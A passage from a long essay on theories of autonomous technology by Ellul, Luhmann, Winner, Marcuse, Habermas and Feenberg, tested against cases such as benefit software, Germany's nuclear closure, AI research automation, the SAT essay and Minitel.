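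The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is one clear exception. Governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which corrected the problem at its source. Substitutes made the agreement easier to reach, and Ellul could add that the correction came from politics rather than from the technological system. But if politics can supply the feedback, the system can be corrected from outside, and the question becomes why such corrections aren't more common.

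The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann observed the same tendency to repair technology with more technology. He held that modern society consists of systems, such as law and the economy, that each produce their own operations from earlier ones. Courts, for instance, can hear about any event, but only further legal decisions can make it lawful or unlawful. Luhmann called this self-production *autopoiesis*.

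Luhmann did not count technology among these systems. Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, reports that Luhmann found the phrase "technological society" exaggerated and placed technology in society's environment, along with nature. But he thought that "high technology", such as nuclear power, has risks that people discover only in use and can manage only by adding more technology. The result is a controllable machine inside one that people can control only to a limited degree.

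Lovasz tries to go further than Luhmann by using Ellul. He argues that high technologies gain a kind of autonomy because they are unpredictable. But unpredictability doesn't show that something directs itself, since dice rolls are unpredictable and dice don't direct themselves.

He also draws on the systems theorist André Reichel, who proposes that technology is a self-producing system with its own code, "work/fail", just as law has "lawful/unlawful". Reichel answers the objection that people give machines their objectives by arguing that engineers can only "irritate" technology or react to operations that begin within it. But the code itself weakens this reply, because somebody has to say what a technology is for before anyone can apply the code. Software that sends out ten thousand letters a day about debts that mostly don't exist works if its purpose is to send letters, but fails if its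 purpose is to collect what people owe.

### Efficient at what?

Ellul's claim about automatic choice has the same gap. No single number ranks one method above another the way four ranks above three. People must decide what result they want and which drawbacks to count before they can call one method more efficient.

Suppose the benefit office has to check 1,000 claims. Caseworkers can do it for £20 a claim, and they send out 10 wrong demands for money. Software can do it for £1 a claim, but it sends out 60. Each wrong demand also costs the family that receives it, through missed rent or days off work to dispute it. Which method is better depends on whether the office counts that cost and how large it is.

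| What the office counts | Caseworkers | Software | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own spending only | £20,000 | £1,000 | Software |
| Also £100 for each wrong demand | £21,000 | £7,000 | Software |
| Also £1,000 for each wrong demand | £30,000 | £61,000 | Caseworkers |

The two methods cost the same when a wrong demand does £380 of damage. Studying the software cannot settle whether the office should include that damage. If the minister says that only departmental spending matters, he has made that choice, and the calculation only applies it. Automatism therefore depends on the kind of decision that Ellul says has disappeared.

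The choice of measure makes no difference when one technique is better on all of them. If a new anaesthetic is safer, cheaper and more comfortable than the old one, hospitals will adopt it whichever of these they care about most. Ellul's surgical example is persuasive because people tend to imagine a case like this. But a patient may have good reason to refuse an operation that adds four months to her life and keeps her in hospital for three of them, even if it is a technical success.

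Ellul could reply that offices nearly always count their own spending and ignore the family's costs, because their spending already appears in the accounts. (Winner developed Ellul's related idea that people adjust their goals to the tools available.) The reply is often true, but it turns automatism into a claim about how institutions behave, which a legislature could affect by requiring the department to compensate people for wrong demands. The cost would then appear in the accounts, and the same software might look like a bad purchase.

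### Whether Ellul treats technique as a person

In 1962 the *Encyclopædia Britannica* sponsored a conference on technology in Santa Barbara. Ellul didn't attend but sent a long essay. Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, agreed with much of it but complained that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". The complaint is understandable, because Ellul writes that technique "tolerates" no judgment, and only a person can tolerate something or refuse to.

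Some later writers embrace the comparison. The New Atlantis cites Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, who describes technology as like a complex organism that often follows its own urges. Ellul rejected this way of thinking. In the introduction to *The Technological System*, he calls the body-like structure of the modern factory "nothing but a simile" and adds that the factory can't function without trained, attentive people who are unwilling to sabotage it. He is just as scornful of the idea that machines think better than people because they are free of passion.

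These disclaimers show that Ellul didn't think technique had a will of its own, but they don't explain how it grows and selects without one. If technique has no will, any claim about what it does should be restatable as a claim about what people do. Self-augmentation is easy to restate this way: many engineers make small improvements, publish or sell them, and build on one another's work. Automatism can be restated too, if managers who choose the more expensive method risk exceeding their budgets or losing out to competitors.

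Ellul's claim that "technique tolerates no judgment from without" is harder to interpret. It could mean that managers ignore moral objections, that objectors lose their jobs, or that nobody thinks to object. A researcher would look for different evidence in each case, such as meeting minutes or records of dismissals. Ellul seldom says which he means, and because he writes about technique as if it were a person, the omission is easy to miss.

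### What would count against him

Critics have also charged that nothing could refute Ellul. For example, Germany seemed to contradict his law that technical progress is irreversible when it gave up nuclear power in April 2023, closing its last three stations although its engineers knew how to run them. But the closure required safety plans, decommissioning methods, forecasts of electricity demand and an efficient civil service, all of which Ellul's definition counts as technique. On that reading, the closure was another technical operation, so it illustrates his theory rather than contradicting it.

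Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested in 1962 that Ellul's concept was too broad. The German case shows why the breadth matters. If every organised way of limiting a technology is itself technique, no limit can count as evidence that people can limit technique.

Ellul's defenders often answer a different charge, that he was a fatalist. The New Atlantis notes that he wrote in the early 1950s, when memories of war were fresh and people had new reasons to fear nuclear weapons, and that his religious writings contain a message of freedom and hope. His actions fit that message. He sheltered Jewish families and resistance fighters during the German occupation, and later campaigned to protect a stretch of coast from mass tourism. This doesn't make his theory easier to test, but it suggests he didn't think resistance was pointless.

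In his foreword to the American edition, Ellul listed developments that could upset his forecast: a general war, an intervention by God, or enough people recognising the threat and asserting their freedom. A defender can therefore say that Ellul described what will happen if people don't act. But Ellul didn't say how many people would be enough, so if technique keeps growing, the defender can always say that too few acted.

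Another defence treats technique as a model, a deliberate simplification that draws attention to a pattern. Ellul gives this reading some support in his later book. He says his concept resembles a model in that it starts from the question "Is looking at the facts in this way useful for understanding?", and he promises to examine where the model fails to match reality. In the earlier book, however, he had insisted that the technical totality was "not a theoretical construct". Exceptions like the German closures don't refute a model, but a model that allows such exceptions can't be used to show that people are unable to refuse a technique.

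Ellul's theory includes a testable claim that organisations adopt a method once it is cheapest by their own accounts, even when the people running them would rather not, and that they seldom go back. A historian could test this by collecting cases and counting the reversals. Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors would count against the claim without disproving it. The result would probably differ between a hospital and a car factory.

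### AI that helps to build AI

Ellul scorned predictions about thinking machines. He mocked authors who assumed that a laboratory experiment would soon be part of everyday life, and with the mathematician John von Neumann in mind, he dismissed talk of a machine that reproduces itself as "infantile anthropocentrism". But AI systems now do part of the work of developing new AI systems. This is the best current candidate for self-augmentation, and it comes close to what he dismissed.

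An early example is NASNet, an image-recognition network that Google researchers produced with AutoML software. One program proposed network designs, computers trained and scored them, and the program used the scores to propose better ones. Azaïs, in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, an essay that applies Ellul to AI, notes that people in the field called the resulting system a "child". He thinks the move towards autonomy comes partly from engineers and partly from a tendency already present in computing.

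The engineers' role is easier to document. They chose the components the program could combine, the pictures the networks had to classify, and accuracy as the score. If they had scored accuracy per unit of electricity instead, a different design might have won. The software searched more designs than people could have tried by hand, but the engineers decided what made one design better than another. Azaïs himself thinks stories about all-powerful machines distract people from what technical systems already do to them.

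Language models now do a much wider range of this work. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People supervised the work, and Anthropic measured the share itself, using its own models as raters.

The rise is steep, but the share of work Claude does is not a measure of how much faster the work gets done. If the 26 per cent is a share of working time, Claude does its part instantly, and everything else takes as long as before, a project would need 74 per cent of the time it used to need, and the pace would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Doubling the pace this way would require eliminating half of the working time. In practice, Claude's part takes some time, and Claude may also speed up the parts that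 people lead. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, found no sustained doubling of pace.

Ellul's law of geometric progress would require more than a single speed-up. If each new model makes researchers 20 per cent faster, but each improvement of the same proportion takes 30 per cent more work than the last, the interval between models grows by about 8 per cent each time (1.3 divided by 1.2). Progress is then slower than geometric, even though AI is helping to build AI. If each model instead makes researchers 50 per cent faster, the interval shrinks by about 13 per cent each time, and progress is faster than geometric. Claude's share of the work isn't enough to determine which case applies, because it measures neither the gain in speed nor the growing difficulty.

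It also leaves open how much the human supervisors matter. Ellul spoke of progress "almost without decisive intervention", which fits if supervisors approve everything but not if they regularly stop lines of research. Figures on how often Anthropic's staff reject or redirect the work that Claude leads would be better evidence about self-augmentation than the size of Claude's share.

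## Winner's argument that goals are adjusted to the available tools

Ellul claimed that technique had become autonomous. Langdon Winner took up the idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He thought it looked bizarre at first sight, but wanted to know why so many level-headed people believed it. He uses "autonomous technology" as a label for every claim that technology has escaped human control. He treats these claims as symptoms, and asks what in people's dealings with machines and organisations prompts them and how much truth they contain.

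Winner had reason to be careful, because Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, had offered runaway technology at Nuremberg as a partial excuse for the Nazi regime's crimes. Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms industry, objected that people may be captives, "but only of other men", and that blaming the weapons distracts attention from whoever orders them. Winner accepted this danger but thought that searching for the people in charge would miss something.

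### From "who governs?" to "what governs?"

People who ask who governs a technological society often arrive at theories of technocracy, in which engineers and scientists become the new ruling class. Winner also asks *what* governs, meaning the conditions and requirements that anyone in power would have to meet, whatever their class or beliefs. If such requirements exist, replacing the people in power should change very little.

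The Russian Revolution looks like a test of Winner's argument. Lenin thought the post office, the railways and the big factories had made administration so simple that anyone who could read, write and do basic arithmetic could take part. Winner thinks advanced technology does the opposite by creating more specialised jobs, so revolutionaries who kept the machinery also had to keep much of the hierarchy. But the Bolsheviks were also fighting a civil war and building a one-party state, and either could have produced a hierarchy whatever technology they kept.

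### Drift, and what a working tool requires

In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland, replaced their dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles. Winner takes the case from a study by the anthropologist Pertti Pelto. The herders could now round up the reindeer in one fast operation, so they stopped spending the winter close to the animals, and the tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, perhaps because the chases strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost money to buy and run, and many families had to sell their animals and give up herding, which soon left a highly egalitarian society with clear winners and losers.

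Nobody intended this outcome when the herders adopted the snowmobile. Winner calls the build-up of such side effects *technological drift*. Drift is a problem for democracies in which people protect themselves by forming interest groups, because they can't organise against effects they haven't noticed. By the time they notice, they can only ask for compensation. Winner adds that modern societies half accept the drift. He describes its unintended consequences as "not not intended", because these societies count on new technology to bring unplanned benefits and seldom plan to prevent the harms.

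The *technological imperative* concerns what people must supply for a technology to work. A car is useless without fuel, repair shops and roads, and each of these needs suppliers of its own. Winner reasons that if people want a result and have chosen a means to it, they must also provide the means to the means. Once they depend on the technology for their basic needs, refusing to provide what it requires looks like madness. A country that runs on electricity, he says, must build as many power stations as it needs.

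"As many as it takes" goes too far, because policy affects how much electricity a modern economy needs. California's electricity use per person stayed roughly flat for decades after the mid-1970s, while it grew in the rest of the United States. A mild climate helped, but so did the state's efficiency standards for buildings and appliances.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a better example of Winner's argument. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit so that it wouldn't have to earn a return. In 2019 they added a profit-making arm, explaining that they would need to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff. In October 2025 that arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The founders had set out to avoid commercial pressure, yet they took much the same steps as people who wanted to get rich. But the pressure came with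 their decision to build the most capable systems, and they could have stayed a non-profit if they had studied small models instead.

### Reverse adaptation

Winner calls the adjustment of ends to fit the available means *reverse adaptation*. It begins with a general aim, such as getting from place to place. Where most people drive, that aim becomes a demand for a car, and then for everything that keeps cars running. A woman who only wanted to visit her sister therefore ends up supporting motorways. Winner similarly remarks that he votes for his power company's entire network whenever he switches on his electric typewriter.

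In the last stage, people measure how well the instrument is working. Any measuring technique registers only some results, and people then begin to work toward those results.

Winner's example is the standardised test that American pupils took for admission to college. Because computers scored the answers, the test could cover only what pupils could show by filling in squares with a pencil. Many pupils spent much of their last year of school practising for it. By the 1970s, teachers feared that pupils were losing basic writing skills. An official of the testing organisation reported their warning that schools would not value writing if the College Board, which ran the test, did not require it.

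This shows that people were worried about pupils' writing, but it doesn't measure a decline, and television might also have done harm. Later events support Winner better. In 2005 the College Board added an essay to the SAT. Les Perelman, who directed a writing programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared sample essays with their scores and found that he could predict them from length alone about nine times out of ten. The test required pupils to write, but it mostly gave them a reason to write at length. The College Board made the essay optional in 2016.

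Adjusting a goal to the available tools doesn't always make it worse. Winner notes that people came to see soap as a necessity only after factories could make it in quantity, and few doctors would want to reverse that. He says such needs are real, but that people don't form them independently of the organisations that supply the product. So a changed goal alone doesn't show that somebody has lost something. In the case of the test, something was lost because the teachers still wanted their pupils to write.

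### How large organisations manage their own direction

Reverse adaptation can happen without anyone wanting it, but Winner thinks large organisations also bring it about. A company that has committed billions to a factory is vulnerable if its customers or the government change their minds. It therefore plans ahead, and the plan comes to include the people who are supposed to direct the company. He lists five things that a large technological system may do:

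1. It controls the markets relevant to its operations.
2. It controls or strongly influences the political processes that supposedly regulate its output and operating conditions.
3. It seeks a "mission" to match its technological capabilities.
4. It propagates or manipulates the needs it also serves.
5. It discovers or creates a crisis to justify its own further expansion.

A "system" here includes both people and machines, so a researcher can check each item by looking at what people in an organisation did. Winner hypothesises that this behaviour becomes more important as large systems come to dominate more of social life, though he doesn't claim that every large system behaves this way. The AI industry gives his hypothesis some support.

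Winner takes his account of *markets* from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. A large firm can buy its suppliers, use its size to dictate prices, or fix prices and amounts years ahead by contract. In October 2025 the chip maker AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with processors that would draw six gigawatts of power. AMD also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million of its shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each if the two met a series of targets. The deal goes well beyond an ordinary chip purchase, but it only secures OpenAI's supplies and doesn't oblige anyone to buy what OpenAI makes with them.

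The evidence on *political control* is mixed. Winner thought it normal for an industry to dominate the commission that regulated it. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to approve the ban. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The companies evidently influence AI policy, but the Senate vote is hard to reconcile with the claim that they control it.

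Winner's example of an organisation in search of a *mission* is NASA. After the Moon landings it proposed a space shuttle, planetary missions and other projects, and Winner thought the underlying argument for them was always that the country shouldn't break up the team. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for "a variety of mission areas". As with NASA, the capability came before the particular use. But NASA had finished its assigned job, whereas OpenAI, for one, did not claim to have built the human-level AI it was aiming for, so the awards are weak evidence that goals are adjusted to the available tools.

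An Australian case loosely fits Winner's item on the creation of *needs*. Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the price. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers by not telling them they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. If the regulator was right, the number of subscribers paying for Copilot was poor evidence of how many people wanted it. The fit is loose because Winner describes firms that make people want a product, while Microsoft could charge customers for Copilot whether or not they wanted it.

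The *crisis* is the closest fit. Winner says it usually takes the form of a threat or a shortage. Military planners discover a "gap" between their weapons and the enemy's when support for new projects fades, and power companies in the 1970s warned of an energy crisis while they advertised appliances that used more power. OpenAI combined threat and shortage in a letter to the White House science office in October 2025. The letter warned of an "electron gap" because China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, and it urged the government to aim for 100 gigawatts a year. Winner accepted that a shortage might be real, but he worried that the organisation hoping to expand often controls the information about it. Outsiders could check the figures for China and the United States, but they knew much less about how much power OpenAI would need.

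One case for each item can't show how common the behaviour is. It also doesn't answer Melman's objection, because owners who want profits would do most of these things anyway. Winner's best reply is that public bodies with no shareholders, such as NASA and the US Army Corps of Engineers, behave similarly.

### Complexity and the loss of agency

Leaders who want to change direction may not know enough to do it. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise, which started a plan to attack in the west. Later that day he heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance. Moltke replied that "it cannot be done". Each of the forty army corps needed 140 trains.

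Winner takes the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman, who also cites evidence that the army could have changed the plan. So the Kaiser may have lost control because he couldn't tell whether his general, Moltke, was right, rather than because the trains were unstoppable. He had the authority to give the order, but he depended on Moltke to tell him whether the army could carry it out.

Winner thinks everyone in a technological society takes most of it on trust, since even a specialist understands only one part. Some of this complexity is visible, as when a form passes through ten offices. Once computers take over the work, the complexity is hidden inside the equipment, and most people never encounter it.

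Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. At the trial of Lieutenant William Calley for the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, his defence presented him as an insignificant member of a vast army, while his superiors said they were too far away to know what was happening. Winner observes that people used both closeness to the killing and distance from it as excuses. He expected the same problem in artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had argued that a programmer may not deserve full credit for a program that develops in ways the programmer can't foresee. Winner replied that, if so, nobody could hold the programmer fully responsible for any damage it did either.

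The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that nobody needs to understand the whole system. If governments change policy in small steps, and every important interest has some agency looking after it, the adjustments will add up to a sensible result. Winner answers that small adjustments also produced the confusion of the modern city. Lindblom's argument is strongest where mistakes are small and people discover them in time to correct them. It applies less well to the Kaiser, who had only one day.

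### Technology as legislation

Winner argues that technology is itself legislation, because it sets conditions that people have to live by, usually without debate. Most reformers say instead that technology needs legislation to limit its risks and share out its costs. Winner recommends that the people a system will affect help design it. He also suggests that systems should be understandable to non-experts and easy to change, and should make people as little dependent on them as possible. Non-experts could understand a ten-line benefit formula, but probably not a model that has learned from a million case files. Winner himself thought these proposals sounded utopian, mainly because existing technologies occupy the space that better ones would need.

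Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, distinguishes two ways a technology can be political. Its design can settle a dispute within a community, or the technology itself can require, or strongly favour, a particular kind of political relationship. The atomic bomb is his clearest example of the second, since no state can safely keep one without a strict chain of command.

Winner's most famous example of a design that settles a dispute is the overpasses on Long Island, New York. He says about two hundred of them are unusually low, some with only nine feet of clearance, because the public official Robert Moses wanted to keep buses off his parkways. This would make it harder for poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, to reach the beaches.

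Critics reply that the authorities banned buses from the parkways, so Moses didn't need low bridges to keep them out, and that other roads led to the coast. In 1999 the sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper produced a timetable for buses to Jones Beach. But the planning historian Thomas Campanella reported in 2017 that bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway were on average more than a foot lower than those on two similar parkways north of the city. The evidence for Moses's motive is still largely what one of his associates told a biographer.

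Even if Moses was innocent, a later government could repeal a ban on buses in an afternoon but would need years to rebuild two hundred bridges. Winner's mechanical tomato harvester avoids the problem of motive. Researchers at the University of California developed it to replace picking by hand. It suited large farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Nobody had to plot against the small growers. (Winner later criticised sociologists of technology for studying the groups that shape a design while neglecting the people it affects.)

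### Taking systems apart to learn from them

Winner's most unusual proposal is "epistemological Luddism". The original Luddites, textile workers of the early nineteenth century, asked whether a new machine improved the product and the work, and they smashed machines that failed this test. Winner suggests that a group agree to disconnect a technology for a time rather than destroy it, observe which habits and needs this reveals, and then decide whether to reconnect it. People could also choose not to repair some systems when they break down. He excludes anything that would endanger life, which rules out the experiment for many of the systems people depend on most.

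Something similar happened by accident in Italy in 2023, when an order from the data protection authority led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. In the short term, experienced Italian programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones produced more and better code. The comparison is imperfect because some programmers may have evaded the block or switched to another tool. The programmers also had no say in whether ChatGPT came back, and that choice was what mattered most to Winner.

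## Marcuse, Habermas and Feenberg on whether technical design can be otherwise

Winner's proposals for better technology assume that engineers could design things differently. Philosophers in the Frankfurt tradition have argued about whether this is possible since the mid-twentieth century. Herbert Marcuse, who worked with Horkheimer in exile, came to think that domination was part of modern science and technology, so a free society would need a new science and new technology. Habermas replied that no other kind of technology is possible, and that the harm comes from applying technical methods to questions people ought to discuss. Feenberg, a former student of Marcuse's, thought people could redesign particular machines without waiting for a new science.

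### The driver who gets what he wants

In *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, Marcuse (1941) still held that machinery could promote either liberty or authoritarian rule. Nazi Germany had shown him that a highly mechanised economy could serve terror and leave people short of goods. His concern was a change in how people reasoned.

Marcuse's example is a man driving to a distant place. He picks his route from a highway map, and signs show him where to stop and what to admire. Someone has put a car park at the best viewpoint. The driver is safe and comfortable and "receives what he wants", and Marcuse doesn't claim that anyone is cheating him. But a driver who insisted on his own way of crossing the country would look like a crank.

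Marcuse contrasted this attitude with an ideal of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when being rational meant testing society's rules by one's own judgement. He thought that in modern industry it had come to mean choosing the best means to a goal somebody else had set. He saw a similar change in the labour movement. To bargain with giant firms, workers had to build large organisations with their own officials, and winning a bigger share then mattered more than the original aim of a different economy.

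Marcuse's example of the driver is weaker than his example of the unions. The driver relies on other people's planning, but he can still oppose the next motorway at a public meeting. Marcuse needed to show that people who follow directions all day stop asking where the roads should go, and he can't show this with a car journey.

### Domination "as technology"

Marcuse later gave up the idea that technology is neutral. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he argued that people build domination into techniques from the start.

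Marcuse first argues that prosperity silences opposition. He describes life in rich industrial countries as "a comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom". People there have more than their parents had, and protest looks pointless or self-defeating to them. He adds that the economy shapes what they want, so their satisfaction doesn't show that they are free.

This makes his theory hard to test, because discontent would count as evidence against the society, while contentment would show only how well the society manages people. Marcuse saw the problem and answered that individuals must decide for themselves which of their needs are real, once they are free to do so, but that puts off the test until after the change he is arguing for. He also admitted that the book wavers between two hypotheses: that industrial society can contain any fundamental change, and that some forces could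 break it open. The student revolts of 1968 therefore didn't refute him, though he had thought containment was the stronger tendency.

Marcuse's second argument concerns science. Modern physicists describe nature in measurable quantities and no longer ask what things are for. This makes nature look like raw material that anyone can use for any purpose. Employers already treat workers as interchangeable units of labour time, and the same habits of measurement help employers manage them. Marcuse concludes that domination now extends itself "not only through technology but *as* technology". He thought that if people lived at peace with one another and with nature, scientists would arrive at different concepts of nature and "establish essentially different facts".

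That last claim could mean that a peaceful society would study different things. If governments moved money from missile research to soil research, for example, researchers would discover facts that nobody now knows. The claim could also mean that scientists would get different answers to the same questions, such as whether lead is harmful. Marcuse can hardly have meant the second, because he denied wanting a return to pre-modern physics and granted that the scientific method is the only one that can now claim validity. The first could be true without domination being part of physics, since it only requires that somebody choose the research budget.

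Feenberg, in *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, finds two strands in Marcuse's thought. One, from Marx, is that capitalism has adapted science and technology to its own needs. The other, closer to Heidegger and Ellul, is that technical reason suits domination in any society. If capitalism is responsible, people could keep most of their engineering and change what it is for, but if technical reason is responsible, they would need another way of reasoning, which nobody has been able to describe.

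### Habermas's reply

Habermas (1968) wrote "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" for Marcuse's seventieth birthday. In it he summarizes Marcuse's reading of Weber, that an unacknowledged form of political domination had established itself under the name of rationality. Habermas shared Marcuse's worry about domination but rejected the idea of a new technology.

Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, explains that Habermas took his argument from the German anthropologist Arnold Gehlen. People first used tools to strengthen or replace their hands and legs. Later they found other sources of energy, then built instruments that extend the senses, and finally machines that take over work of the brain. At each stage, a device takes over part of what people do to get a result. Habermas concluded that technology is a "project of the human species as a whole"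 and not of one class or period. As long as people have to work to live, they will need to control things, under socialism as well as capitalism.

Marcuse had suggested that people might treat nature as a partner. Habermas thought this described *interaction*, his term for activity in which people try to understand one another. Interaction follows shared norms, while *work* follows technical rules and succeeds or fails by its results. In a lecture of the same year, *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies* (1968), he drew a matching distinction between technical questions, about how to reach a given goal, and practical questions, about which norms people should live by. How the benefit office can recover an overpayment cheaply is a technical question, but whether a family should have to repay money that the office sent by mistake is a practical one.

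Habermas argued that governments had begun to treat practical questions as technical. After the crises of early capitalism, the state took on the job of keeping the economy stable. Politics became a matter of preventing breakdowns, which specialists can do without public debate. Meanwhile, industry and the military had turned research into the main source of economic growth. Politicians who depend on growth then seem to have no choice but to do what technical progress requires, and elections come to be about which administrators should do it.

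He called this outlook *technocratic consciousness* and said it was false. Social interests still determined the direction and pace of technical progress, he argued, but progress looked "quasi-autonomous" because the public no longer discussed those interests. This is a rival explanation for much of what impressed Ellul. If Habermas is right, the belief that nobody can steer technology helps keep people from trying.

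He also thought this outlook harder to criticise than older ideologies. Nineteenth-century defenders of capitalism claimed that employers and workers made contracts as free equals, so critics could point to how unequal they were. A government that promises only growth and security makes no such claim about justice for critics to challenge.

Habermas's account fits some institutions much better than others. In Britain the government sets an inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. Few voters debate the effect on people with mortgages. But practical questions evidently hadn't disappeared from politics, since British voters argued for years about leaving the European Union, and a majority chose to leave although most economists warned of the cost.

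Ben Agger, a sociologist who defended Marcuse's "new science" in 1976, complained that by rejecting it Habermas had settled for political reform and abandoned Marx. Iijima (2025), in *Habermas' Critique of Marcuse and the Communicative Turn*, is more sympathetic to Habermas, arguing that he was trying to rescue Marcuse's theory and that this attempt produced the early versions of his own theory of communication.

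### Money and power in place of discussion

Habermas set out that theory in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). Two neighbours who share a fence can talk and agree on who will repair it. Either can ask the other for reasons, and the agreement lasts as long as both accept those reasons. But millions of strangers can't arrange the supply of bread this way.

Habermas calls money and administrative power *steering media*. A shopper who hands over £2 for a loaf needn't persuade the baker that she deserves it. When the tax office sends a demand, the taxpayer usually complies because the office has the legal means to make him. Habermas calls the parts of society that run on money and administrative power the *system*, and the background of shared understandings that people draw on when they talk the *lifeworld*.

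Habermas had no objection to steering media in trade and administration, where they save a great deal of argument. He thought they did harm when they replaced conversation in activities that depend on it, such as bringing up children or deciding what people owe each other. He called this the colonisation of the lifeworld, and the welfare state was one of his main examples. Welfare law gives people rights they badly need, but to apply it, officials have to reduce a person's life story to categories they can process, and the remedy they offer is usually money. For example, if a man stops working after his wife's death, they give his case a code and pay him a weekly rate.

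Habermas was writing about paper files, so the benefit office would have had this problem before it bought any software. But a caseworker can write a note in the margin of a paper form, and a web page may have no space for one.

The boundary between system and lifeworld is less clear than Habermas suggests. In *The Critique of Power*, Honneth connects this boundary with Habermas's earlier separation of work from interaction, and objects that it makes organisations look free of norms and everyday life look free of power. A caseworker who waives a debt, for example, is following a norm within a bureaucracy, and a husband who controls the only bank account has power over his wife whether or not a bureaucracy is involved.

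Feenberg suggested treating technology as another steering medium. A turnstile, for example, lets in one person per ticket without anybody arguing with the crowd. Habermas has little to say about questions such as who decided how the turnstile should work and whether a wheelchair would fit through it.

### Can Habermas criticise a design?

Feenberg thought Habermas had made such questions impossible to ask. If technical reasoning is neutral as long as people keep it in its proper place, critics can object to how far technology has spread, but not to how it is designed. Citizens could debate whether the benefit office should use software at all, but would have to leave the software's design to the programmers.

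Oraldi defends Habermas by distinguishing technique from technology. He uses *technique* more narrowly than Ellul, to mean a procedure for getting a result, such as a way of cooking rice. *Technology* means the artificial things people make and live with. Oraldi thinks Habermas conflated the two. A critic who separates them can accept that people in every period have wanted to control their surroundings and still ask whose interests shaped a particular device. Habermas's own remark that social interests determine the direction of technical progress gives Oraldi some support.

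Oraldi adds that people also use technology to express themselves and to meet one another. A hammer fits Habermas's category of work well enough, but people use a telephone for interaction.

This shows that Habermas's theory has room for criticism of designs, though it doesn't supply any. The theory also makes techniques look more neutral than they are. A council might allocate housing by awarding points for each year an applicant has lived in the town. Newcomers will wait longer even if a clerk adds up the points by hand, because the procedure itself is biased.

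### The technical code

Feenberg examines the standards a design has to meet and asks where they came from. In one of his examples, boilers on American steamboats kept exploding in the first half of the nineteenth century, killing thousands of people. Owners resisted regulation because safer boilers cost more. In 1852 Congress passed an effective law that limited pressures and required inspectors to test boilers. Engineers now treat strong walls and safety valves as part of what a boiler is, so a boiler without a valve wouldn't count as a more efficient model.

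Feenberg uses the term *technical code* for a standard in which a social demand has become a technical requirement. The concept is a reply to the usual claim that every safety or environmental rule reduces efficiency. A rule may cost money when it is new, but once the code has changed, engineers compare only designs that satisfy it. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg says that a "technological unconscious" then hides the standard's origin, so that people forget the protest behind it and see only a specification.

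Feenberg describes any technical object at two levels, which he originally called primary and secondary *instrumentalisation*. At the primary level, people take something out of its surroundings and strip it down to its useful properties, as loggers do when they fell a tree and remove the branches and bark. At the secondary level, they fit it into a social world and give it a meaning. Building rules and customers' habits determine how thick a board should be, and so which trees are worth felling. He meant the levels as two aspects of one process, since the loggers know about the building trade before they pick up a saw. Readers took him to mean that engineers first make a neutral object and society adds values afterwards, so in 2017 he renamed the levels causal and cultural functionalisation.

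Feenberg has to explain why factories under capitalism and communism looked so alike, which Ellul had taken as a sign that technique follows its own course. He answers that the Soviet Union copied Western technology. In 1929, for example, its government signed a contract with Ford for help building a car factory. According to Feenberg, Western owners had developed machines that set the pace of work and needed less skill, partly so that they could make unmotivated employees produce. Soviet planners imported this form of control along with the machines.

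Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet government had decades to redesign its factories and no shareholders to satisfy. Feenberg's concept of *operational autonomy* helps explain the rest. He means managers' freedom to decide without answering to the people their decisions affect. Managers with this freedom tend to choose workable designs that preserve it. Each choice may be rational by engineering standards, and Soviet managers had as much reason to make it as American ones.

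Feenberg thinks that technical change often comes from a kind of translation, in which the public identifies a harm and experts turn the complaint into a specification. In Flint, Michigan, residents noticed in 2014 that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad, and a scientist's tests helped to establish that it contained lead. The scientist measuring the lead and the parents worried about their children's brains could both talk about health. Feenberg doesn't want the public to replace the engineers, and he concedes that the public can be dangerously wrong, as opponents of vaccination are.

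Feenberg is more optimistic about where translation leads. He argues that a good redesign can combine demands that seemed to conflict, as the electric car does for commuters and environmentalists. The electric car does address the conflict over exhaust fumes, but it does little for anyone who wanted fewer roads.

### How Minitel became a place to talk

Feenberg's best-known case is Minitel, a small terminal with a screen and keyboard that the French telephone authority began giving to households in the early 1980s. The government wanted to modernise the country and expected people to use the terminals to look things up, starting with telephone numbers, which would save printing directories.

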